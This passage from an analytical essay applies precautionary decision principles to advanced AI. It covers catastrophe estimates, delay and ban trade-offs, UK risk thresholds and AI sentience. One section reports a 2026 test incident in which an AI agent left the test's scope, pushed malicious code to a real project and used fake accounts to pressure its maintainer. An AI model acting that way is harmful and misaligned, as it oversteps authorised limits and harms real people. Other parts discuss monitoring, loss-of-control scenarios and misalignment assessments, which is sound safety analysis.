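He also criticises Peterson's version of the principle for considering only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. For example, a team might have two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first would kill them in one possible situation, which has a 10% chance of arising. The second would kill them in any of eight situations, each with a 3% chance. Peterson's version compares 10% with 3% and so favours the second method, although its total chance of killing the team is 24%.

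### Stewart's extension

Stewart (2024) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that both contradictions still arise under much weaker assumptions. Peterson had assumed that people can compare the likelihood of any two events. Stewart instead represents a person's uncertainty by a set of probability assignments, and one event is at least as likely as another only if it is at least as probable under every assignment in the set. If war is more probable than plague under some assignments but less probable under others, the person can't compare their likelihood.

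Stewart also doesn't assume that people can rank their options, only that they can say which ones are acceptable. For example, a person torn between patriotism and pacifism might feel drawn both to ranking fighting first, serving as a medic second and refusing to serve last, and to the reverse ranking. If they accept any option that comes first in at least one ranking, then fighting and refusing are acceptable, but serving as a medic is not. They need not regard fighting and refusing as equally good, or be able to weigh one against the other.

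To derive the second contradiction, Stewart needs only one pair of options like X and Y, in which the option that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. The argument doesn't require specifying exactly what extra benefit would make up for the extra danger, or assuming that all outcomes share a common measure of value. So Boyer-Kassem's appeal to incommensurable values is not enough to avoid the contradiction. Stewart's version also gives the right answer about the nuclear plant, because it counts every situation in which the team dies.

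A defender can still use the lexical rule to deny that any such pair exists, but then no benefit, however large, justifies a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe. Or the defender could define "sufficiently more likely" to mean that the extra danger outweighs the extra benefit. But when the probabilities are known, the principle would then add nothing to expected utility.

Boyer-Kassem suggests avoiding the problem another way, by saying that precaution matters most when people can't list the possible outcomes, as in the early decades of chlorofluorocarbon use. Stewart replies that the list may be provisional and imprecise, and doubts that a precautionary principle could be much use without a list. Gardiner can't take Boyer-Kassem's approach in any case, because maximin requires a worst outcome for each option.

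Gardiner can avoid the theorems in a different way, because they concern principles that favour the option less likely to lead to catastrophe, and maximin does not. It ranks X and Y equally because their worst outcomes are equally bad, so it allows people to choose Y and satisfies Stewart's condition about trade-offs. It also ranks the two plant sites equally, which means rejecting Peterson's assumption that making the worse outcome less likely makes an option better. Maximin is therefore consistent, but only because it treats a 2% chance of catastrophe the same as a 5% chance. This is hard to defend when people know the chances. Under pure Knightian uncertainty they don't, so they usually couldn't apply a principle that required comparing them.

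Stewart suggests reconciling precaution with trade-offs by applying them in turn. A person first keeps every option that has the highest expected utility on at least one of their probability assignments, then chooses the remaining option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the election example, this rule eliminates the sure payment that maximin selects, because on every probability assignment one of the bets has a higher expected utility. If acting and refraining could both end in catastrophe and the person has no idea how likely either catastrophe is, both options pass the first step. Each has a lowest expected utility of −L, so the rule leaves them tied, as maximin does.

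## For advanced AI, are probabilities unreliable and the gains forgone small?

Whether Rawls's conditions hold for advanced AI depends on the precaution, as it did for climate policy. Extra safeguards, such as more testing, better security and closer monitoring, let developers keep building more capable systems. A delay stops or slows that work for a limited time so that safety research can catch up. A lasting ban stops it indefinitely. Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. The outcome people fear most is that nobody can control such a system and it kills everyone.

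Some proposals fall between a delay and a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit the largest training runs (the computations that produce new AI models) and restrict research leading towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI. The aim is to postpone superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which could take decades. A delay that long would in effect be a ban for someone who is now 80, though not for someone who is 20.

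### Estimates of catastrophe

The table gives some prominent estimates. The 2022 figures come from a forecasting tournament and appear in Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scher and colleagues cite the next three, and the newest come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting world events.

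| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | late 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters | late 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | median 0.38%, top quarter 1% or more |
| Researchers at leading AI conferences | 2023 | an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at all tasks | 38% put it at 10% or more |
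| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | cited in 2025 | something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions. "Catastrophic" could cover either extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity, though extinction is much worse. The estimates also depend on the date. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the 2026 panel puts the chance of AI killing over 10% of people at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the figure is 62%.

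But answers to a single question also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the upper quartile put the chance of extinction at least a hundred times higher than a superforecaster at the lower quartile did, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts' own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts about AI, and disagreement between experts for the other half. So even a forecaster who ignored everyone else's forecasts would usually be very unsure.

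### Is there any basis for a number?

Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. We can't determine this from past frequencies. He also asks, rhetorically, on what basis a Bayesian, someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, could choose between the figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a similar conclusion in more detail. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing like human extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact from thousands of small ones because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.

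Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a history of successful predictions can support a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk when there are neither records nor a theory to base it on. Skill at calling elections may not carry over to extinction, they argue, and ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. In their example, one forecaster gives the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Track records are therefore almost useless for choosing between an estimate of 1% and one of one in a million. They could more easily expose someone who gives 30% to events with a 1% chance, at least for events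 that happen often enough to check.

This is close to Rawls's first condition, and Narayanan and Kapoor care about it for a similar reason. They don't object to private forecasts, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to the public. Rawls also cared about justification, but he took it as a reason for caution, while they take it as a reason against burdensome restrictions. Unreliable estimates can't settle which of them is right, because if a risk estimate of 10% is too poorly supported to justify a ban, an estimate of 0.01% is also too poorly supported to show that carrying on is safe.

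Scher and colleagues think rough estimates are good enough. They regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The 10% figure doesn't have to be exact, because even a 1% risk would be much higher than the risks society already spends heavily to prevent.

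### No probability, or a wide range?

Whether anyone has a usable probability depends on the evidence behind the estimates, so their spread does not by itself show that nobody has one. When two doctors disagree about a patient, one may have seen a scan that the other has not. And if every forecaster had picked 5% for no reason, their agreement would not make the figure reliable.

The medians of expert panels put the probability of disasters on the largest scale between roughly 0.4% and 10%, so someone who trusts them has bounded uncertainty. Someone who gives equal credence to every published view has almost no bounds, because Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is a good way to tell which forecasters to trust. But they also argue that the estimates are probably too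 high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting. Their argument is a judgment about likelihood, so a wide range seems a better description of most people's position, including the sceptics'.

A wide range of probability estimates is enough for some decisions. Suppose safeguards would halve the chance of catastrophe and cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe would. They are worth having if the chance of catastrophe without them is above about 0.2%, and even the superforecasters' median estimate is higher than that.

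Deciding whether to delay is harder because it depends on how much a delay would reduce the danger, which estimates of the total danger do not show. The 2026 panel comes closest to estimating this, with medians of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. But a world in which AI happens to advance slowly may differ from one in which governments hold it back.

Narayanan and Kapoor now favour measures that depend less on such figures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI may transform society, but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They want resilience to be central to managing the risks. Better hospitals and more secure power grids, for example, would be useful whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

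### Harms that nobody has thought of

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that for the most advanced AI, people can't list the possible outcomes, so the problem goes beyond Knightian uncertainty. Doctors testing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, no one has thought of some of the possible harms.

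Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating this would gradually identify harms that no one had imagined. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. If the method worked for AI, the resulting probability estimates would weaken the case for maximin.

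Under maximin, an incomplete list of possible outcomes is less of a problem for the risky option than for the cautious one. Someone who already counts human extinction as the worst outcome of developing superintelligence doesn't need to know every way it could happen. But to claim that a ban guarantees a tolerable minimum, people must be able to rule out disasters that the ban itself might cause, including ones nobody has imagined.

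### What would a ban give up?

Sunstein thinks Rawls's second condition, that the gains forgone are small, plainly fails if the aim is to eliminate AI's worst-case scenarios, because people would lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how large the gains might be. He considers only people who are alive now, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that people could control might cure ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Compared with never launching it, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if:

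(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%, the break-even probability calculated as in the Chicago example, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. In Rawls's cases the gain is tiny compared with the loss, but here the gain is 34 times as large as the loss. On these assumptions a lasting ban has the lower expected value at every estimate in the table, so it hardly matters that the estimates are unreliable.

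The conclusion depends on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, which lowers the break-even probability to a third. In a separate round of the 2026 panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. If those ten extra years were the whole gain, the break-even probability would be 20%.

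The panel's slow-progress world, in which AI remains a capable assistant, resembles the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, so comparing its forecasts with those for rapid progress gives a rough idea of the gains a halt would forgo. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 with slow progress, and 500,000 with rapid progress. They also expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year by 2050, from about 2% now. Forecasters thought average life satisfaction would hardly change in either case, but this doesn't show that the gains are small, because the average leaves out people who have died of these diseases.

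In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom assumes people care mainly about their own well-being. He writes that if ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would probably think the question absurd. If he is right, many people care little about the gains, at least compared with what they already have. A person who cared only about lifespan and still refused a 10% risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40 would have to value the longer life at no more than about 1.1 times the shorter one. That valuation sounds odd, but people also have reason to refuse because they care about their grandchildren and future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Häggström adds that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority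 of the world's population.

Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor usually have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Rawls's second condition might therefore hold for a healthy 30-year-old but not for someone dying of cancer, and a government deciding for both can't assume that the guaranteed minimum is satisfactory.

### Does a delay only postpone the benefits?

Supporters of a delay can rightly reply that it only postpones the benefits for people who live to see them. But about 62 million people die each year, and for them a year's delay is as bad as a ban. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% now, waiting a year raises life expectancy only if it lowers that chance to below about 7.8%.

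The model also yields a best length for the delay:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe from launching now, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are annual death rates before and after a successful launch. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of catastrophe now | Best delay if research cuts it by 10% a year | Best delay if research halves it every year |
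|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A person who can't tell which row or column applies doesn't know whether to wait nine years or not at all, so Rawls's first condition is closer to being met for a delay than for the other options. The loss from delaying could be anywhere from trivial to enormous. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so he generally favours developing the system quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

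The gains forgone by adopting safeguards are likely to be smaller, even if safeguards take up much of a developer's effort. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contains a model in which slower research delays new capabilities less than proportionately, because the developer has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages. Suppose a lab is two years from superintelligence, its computing power triples every year, and its progress is proportional to the power it uses. By the model's formula, moving half of that power from capability research to other work would delay superintelligence by about seven months, whereas a proportionate delay would be two years.

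### If other developers continue

Restraint may not improve the worst outcome if others carry on. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that can each race to build superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that wins the race without pausing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure the paper bases on expert surveys, and a catastrophe would ruin both states. The worst outcomes for one state are:

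| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | rival wins safely | catastrophe |
| Race | catastrophe | catastrophe |

A state that can't control its rival faces a possible catastrophe whether or not it pauses, so maximin favours neither option. If the states can bind each other to pause, the worst outcome is that the other one wins without a catastrophe. The states can therefore guarantee this minimum only by acting together, and a state that dreads domination by its rival may not find even that satisfactory.

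Catastrophe becomes less likely even when only one state pauses. If the states are evenly matched and moderately uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 15% when both race and about 10% when only one does. If the winner also takes everything, each state prefers to join a rival's pause when catastrophe is at least 0.76 times as bad as a safe victory is good. It prefers to pause even against a racing rival when catastrophe is more than about 2.2 times as bad. Between those levels, each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Maximin can't distinguish these cases, and doing so requires the 15% figure or something like it.

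Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. Agreements may also weaken with time. In one scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), when a pause begins, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years of full compliance it would need less than six, because computing power keeps growing. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher is more hopeful about an American–Chinese agreement not to build superintelligence, because he thinks the dangers will be easier to see as AI systems become more capable.

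Even a pause that everyone respects may not be safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose extra research makes later development safer but prolongs its exposure to existing dangers. In this model, a pause can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom warns that a pause might push development into secret military programmes or lead to a sudden leap when it ends. A ban would also leave other dangers in place. In the panel's slow-progress world, the median expert attributed only about 30% of global catastrophe risk to AI.

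Under maximin, delays and safeguards face the same problem that Gardiner had with emissions cuts, because they don't change the worst outcome if catastrophe remains a realistic possibility afterwards. Only a lasting, worldwide ban could rule out superintelligence altogether, but it also gives up the most. So for advanced AI, the precautions that give up the least, and therefore best satisfy Rawls's condition about gains, are the least able to provide the guaranteed minimum that the condition refers to.

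| Option | Are the probabilities unreliable? | Are the gains forgone small? | Does it secure a minimum? | Who disputes this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards | Partly, but a rough range may be enough | Usually | No, because development continues | Narayanan and Kapoor reject using the estimates for policy; Scher and colleagues think only a halt is adequate |
| Delay | Largely, because nobody knows how much danger it would remove | Partly, since people who die waiting lose everything | Only while it lasts, and only if rivals join | Bostrom thinks long delays are seldom worth the deaths; Scher and colleagues would accept decades |
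| Lasting ban | Partly, but this hardly matters if the gains are as large as Bostrom thinks | No, unless people care little about much longer lives | Only against AI, and only if it is worldwide and enforced | Sunstein and Bostrom stress the lost benefits; Häggström doubts that people would take the gamble |

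## When an AI catastrophe is called realistic or unacceptable, what probability is implied?

Governments, AI companies and campaigners describe AI catastrophes as "realistic", "credible" or "unacceptable", usually without saying how likely a catastrophe must be for the word to apply. British officials have come closer than most to giving a number, because they have to decide which disasters the country should prepare for.

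### The UK's cut-offs

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the National Security Risk Assessment, the British government's internal ranking of dangers, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. They object that such a rule misses new and uncertain risks like those posed by advanced AI.

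The official wording is less strict than this suggests. In an undated description of the method, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials require "a credible possibility" that a risk will occur in the next two years. They can establish this by showing that the event has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, or by producing credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry out a certain type of attack and that the country is vulnerable to it.

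A flood therefore has to meet a probability threshold, which takes a likelihood judgment of the third grade, but a terrorist attack does not have to meet one. If officials know that a group wants to release a nerve agent, employs a chemist and could walk into an unguarded station, they need not estimate the chance that it will try. This part of the test resembles Shue's because it depends on whether the means of causing the disaster exist. Separate rules for the National Risk Assessment, in another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), treat attacks in much the same way but require other hazards to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, again about 1 in 100,000 a year.

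AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. Criminals who use AI to make a weapon act intentionally, but a system may escape control without anyone intending it. If officials treat that as an accident, it needs a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 a year to make the list. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the required level. But someone who thinks nearly all the danger lies after 2050 could accept that estimate and still put next year's chance below 1 in 100,000. AI would then be left off the list more because of the list's short horizon than because of the probability of extinction by 2100.

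Officials can also set a risk aside for later review because they don't have enough evidence to assess it. Rawls drew the opposite lesson from missing evidence, since for him not knowing the probabilities was a reason to attend to the worst case. An unfamiliar danger from AI could fully satisfy his first condition and, for the same reason, never reach the British list. (The document also gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is actually 1 in 10 million.)

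Hilton made a similar complaint to a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*. He argued that the cut-off requires fairly accurate estimates of likelihood, and that where nobody can make them, officials have to exclude risks on the basis of "extremely speculative estimates". Before Covid-19, the government's public register put the possible death toll from emerging infectious diseases at up to 100, and the health department planned mainly for influenza. Civil servants told Hilton that this was reasonable on the evidence available in 2017, although academic papers had by then warned that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. Officials added volcanic ash to their list only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, despite records of a much larger danger in the 1700s.

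In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious threats over two. They call every listed risk a "realistic" possibility and plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". This exclusion sets another probability threshold, but they give no number for it. The number is hard to infer from the examples, because the officials also describe a total failure of the electricity network as highly unlikely and tell people to prepare for it.

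"Reasonable" may not refer to likelihood at all. Hilton found that officials had chosen their worst case for influenza partly by asking what it was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". Planners using that approach could leave out a worse pandemic just because hospitals could not cope with it.

The current guide lists AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, and officials assess chronic risks by a separate method. They also consider how AI might worsen sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. So the likelihood cut-off for sudden emergencies doesn't directly decide whether AI belongs in the government's plans. Mengesha and colleagues think this approach leaves the country poorly prepared for a sudden crisis caused by AI.

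A low probability threshold does less harm in a risk register than in Gardiner's principle, which gives full weight to every realistic outcome. British officials score the likelihood and impact of each danger they list, so a very improbable one need not take up much of the budget.

### Preparing without a forecast

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to plan without likelihoods. They ask what capabilities a government would need if, for example, an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers. Someone would have to detect it, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down. This planning requires only a likelihood judgment of the first grade, that the scenario is possible.

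Governments can't afford every capability, so they also need a way to choose among them. Mengesha and colleagues compiled 28 scenarios, chosen for variety rather than likelihood, and rate each capability by the share of scenarios in which it would help. So far they have rated 13 of 65 capabilities, mostly by their own judgment. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the response would fail if any one of 12 of those 13 capabilities were missing.

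Counting scenarios brings back a difficulty from Milnor's axioms. Suppose tracking computer chips would help in three scenarios out of ten, and stockpiling vaccines in four. If someone divides one of the chip scenarios into three versions, tracking chips helps in five out of twelve and stockpiling vaccines still in four, so the ranking reverses although nothing in the world has changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. Another of their rules, close in spirit to maximin, avoids the problem by giving priority to any capability that has no substitute, so that no single gap can ruin the response.

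### Red lines and acceptable risks

The UK's cut-offs concern what is realistic, while campaigners more often talk about what is unacceptable. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for clear and verifiable thresholds to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of thinking to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines outright instead of trying to manage the danger.

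This is the severity reading of "unacceptable". Governments did not have to estimate the chance of a chemical attack before they banned chemical weapons. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a chemical weapons treaty prohibits making and using a particular thing, whereas developers might cause an AI catastrophe by accident while building something useful. A rule against every activity that could possibly end in catastrophe would forbid far too much, as it did for the driver going to the pharmacy, so someone has to decide which activities come too close to catastrophe.

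AI companies usually draw this line at a capability. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, find that the thresholds in use are "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". One common phrase is "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Uplift means that the person is more likely to succeed with the AI than without it, which is a comparison and so a likelihood judgment of the second grade. "Meaningful" requires the increase to be large enough, but nobody has specified how large. An AI system that raised a novice's chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000 would multiply it by ten, as would one that raised it from 1% to 10%, but the second would be far more dangerous.

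California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives numbers for harm but not for probability. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Two developers could agree on how many people a misused system might kill and still disagree about whether "plausibly" means one in 100 or one in a million.

The European Union uses both senses of "unacceptable". Its AI Act prohibits certain systems outright. For the most advanced models, an accompanying code of practice requires developers to estimate the risks to society and decide whether those risks are acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the code calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating risk but doesn't define them. Extra safeguards often leave the worst possible outcome unchanged, so a developer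 who says they have made a risk acceptable must mean that this outcome is now improbable enough.

| Phrase | Who uses it | What someone must judge to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| "Credible possibility" of an accident or natural hazard | UK risk assessment | The chance is at least 1 in 100,000 a year (third grade) |
| "Credible possibility" of an attack | UK risk assessment | Somebody is willing and able to carry it out (first grade) |
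| "Universally unacceptable" risk | Campaigners for red lines | The outcome is possible and terrible (first grade) |
| "Meaningful uplift" | AI companies | Harm is likelier with the AI than without it (second grade), and by enough to matter |
| "Acceptable" systemic risk | Developers under the EU code | The chance of harm is below some level (third grade) |

Jackson and colleagues want regulators to replace vague phrases with measurable probabilities, but they describe serious obstacles. One is that most models of AI risk treat the steps in a disaster as independent. Suppose an attack requires five steps, and an attacker using AI has a one in ten chance of completing each. The attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding if the steps are independent, but a one in ten chance if an AI system good enough for the first step is always good enough for the rest. A model with ten such probabilities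 has 45 pairs that might be related, and experts would seldom have data on most of them.

### A test that went wrong

Shue's test could avoid these calculations, because it depends on whether people understand the mechanism of a disaster and see the conditions for it building up. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on both points.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) was testing the hacking skills of AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

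In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found out when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

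Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026) ran simulated versions of the test to find out why the model had behaved this way. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in this one.

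Researchers now have a documented example of an AI system pursuing a legitimate goal by harmful means that nobody had authorised. This is much better evidence than the man with the wallet had for the stranger's nuclear strike, but it covers only the beginning of the path to a catastrophe. To cause one, a system would also have to evade its monitors for much longer, resist attempts to shut it down and do harm on an enormous scale. Nobody can yet describe how a loss of control could lead to human extinction in the detail that glaciologists can give for the ice sheet.

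The evidence that the conditions are developing is also mixed. The institute notes that people increasingly give AI systems long tasks without supervising them. But it stresses that developers do not offer the public the versions it tested, which had safeguards off.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under the same conditions could easily be between 11% and 35%. This is a usable probability only for unauthorised actions in that test, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't turn it into a probability of catastrophe. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. Treating it as evidence requires only a judgment of the second grade.

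### "Low" and "very unlikely"

Companies that release AI systems have to go further and say that the danger is small enough. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. (A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) Anthropic supports this with four claims, based on different kinds of evidence, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If it did exist, the company thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm.

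Words like these express probability only loosely. Suppose a model is "very unlikely" to be misaligned, and a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe unless the safeguards worked, which is "somewhat likely." If those phrases mean 5% and 60%, the chance of catastrophe is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If they mean 1% and 80%, it is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. A reader could call either figure low, though the first is ten times the second.

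METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

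This reasoning combines both approaches to realism. "Low" is a judgment of the third grade, that a probability lies below some level. But the judgment rests on the mechanism: a system that can't carry out a step the disaster requires can't cause the disaster, whatever its aims. Someone who accepts this reason doesn't need to know how likely the system is to be misaligned, but they do need to check whether the reason still holds whenever developers build a more capable system.

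In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the danger from AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. With much greater access to Anthropic's private data, it agreed that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People can therefore recognise that a condition for a disaster may be in place and still think the disaster improbable. Under Shue's test, they should take the danger seriously, but the test doesn't determine how much they should give up to prevent it.

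### Could an AI system suffer?

Discussions of whether AI systems might be sentient, meaning capable of feelings such as pain or pleasure, involve a similar choice between a number and a phrase. *The Edge of Sentience* (Jonathan Birch, 2024) recommends precautions when the evidence implies a "realistic possibility" of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, but doesn't give a number. *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, 2023) argues that people owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and supposes that a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

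The two approaches would often lead to the same precautions, but they can go wrong in different ways. Birch's threshold can vary from case to case, as it seemed to for the minister and the dam, because whether it is irresponsible to ignore a risk depends partly on how bad the suffering would be and how easily people could prevent it. Two people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about what is irresponsible. Sebo and Long's threshold leaves less room for such disagreement, but anyone applying it must be able to tell whether a system's chance of being conscious is above or below one in a thousand.

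McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, doubts that anyone can estimate precisely how likely an AI is to be conscious. Researchers disagree about which features are signs of consciousness, how much weight each deserves, whether the signs mean the same in a machine as in an animal, and whether a machine could be conscious at all. Any estimate will therefore have a large margin of error. If that margin includes the threshold for taking precautions, people can't tell whether to take them.

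For example, someone might think there is between a 1% and a 50% chance that computers can be conscious. Assuming that they can, this person puts the chance that a particular system is conscious at between 1% and 20%. Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold, while the two high ones give 10%, a hundred times the threshold. More research on the system might narrow the second range, but it would do little to settle whether computers can be conscious at all.

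The problem is less serious when precautions require little. A developer who wrongly concludes that the chance is above one in a thousand loses very little by letting a chatbot end an abusive conversation. McClelland accepts that the precautionary approach is meant for measures that require fairly little. But he adds that even these use resources that could help beings who certainly can suffer, and that a sentient system might deserve much more than such measures.

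The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on building any system that might be conscious, which would avoid the need to estimate the chance that it is. This seems to require only a judgment of the first grade, that consciousness is possible. McClelland objects that people disagree about that too. Some think they can confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, while others think they can't. Those who rule it out need not think it strictly impossible, only improbable enough to dismiss, which again raises the question of where to set the threshold.

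McClelland suggests looking for something easier to detect than consciousness. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so people can conclude that sharks don't experience colour even without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, researchers could ask whether an AI system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it has none, it can't suffer. Jurkovic and colleagues reasoned the same way about catastrophe when they set aside a hard question about a system's aims because the system lacked the capabilities needed to cause one.

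This method is better at ruling out a danger than at showing that it is serious. A language model might respond as if something were unpleasant only because it learned to do so from human writing. Even if researchers found states that would feel bad to a conscious system, they would still not know whether the system was conscious. McClelland therefore recommends not building systems with such states. He admits that this might mean giving up a lot if advanced AI turned out to need them, in which case Rawls's condition about gains could fail.

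### What a delay has to achieve

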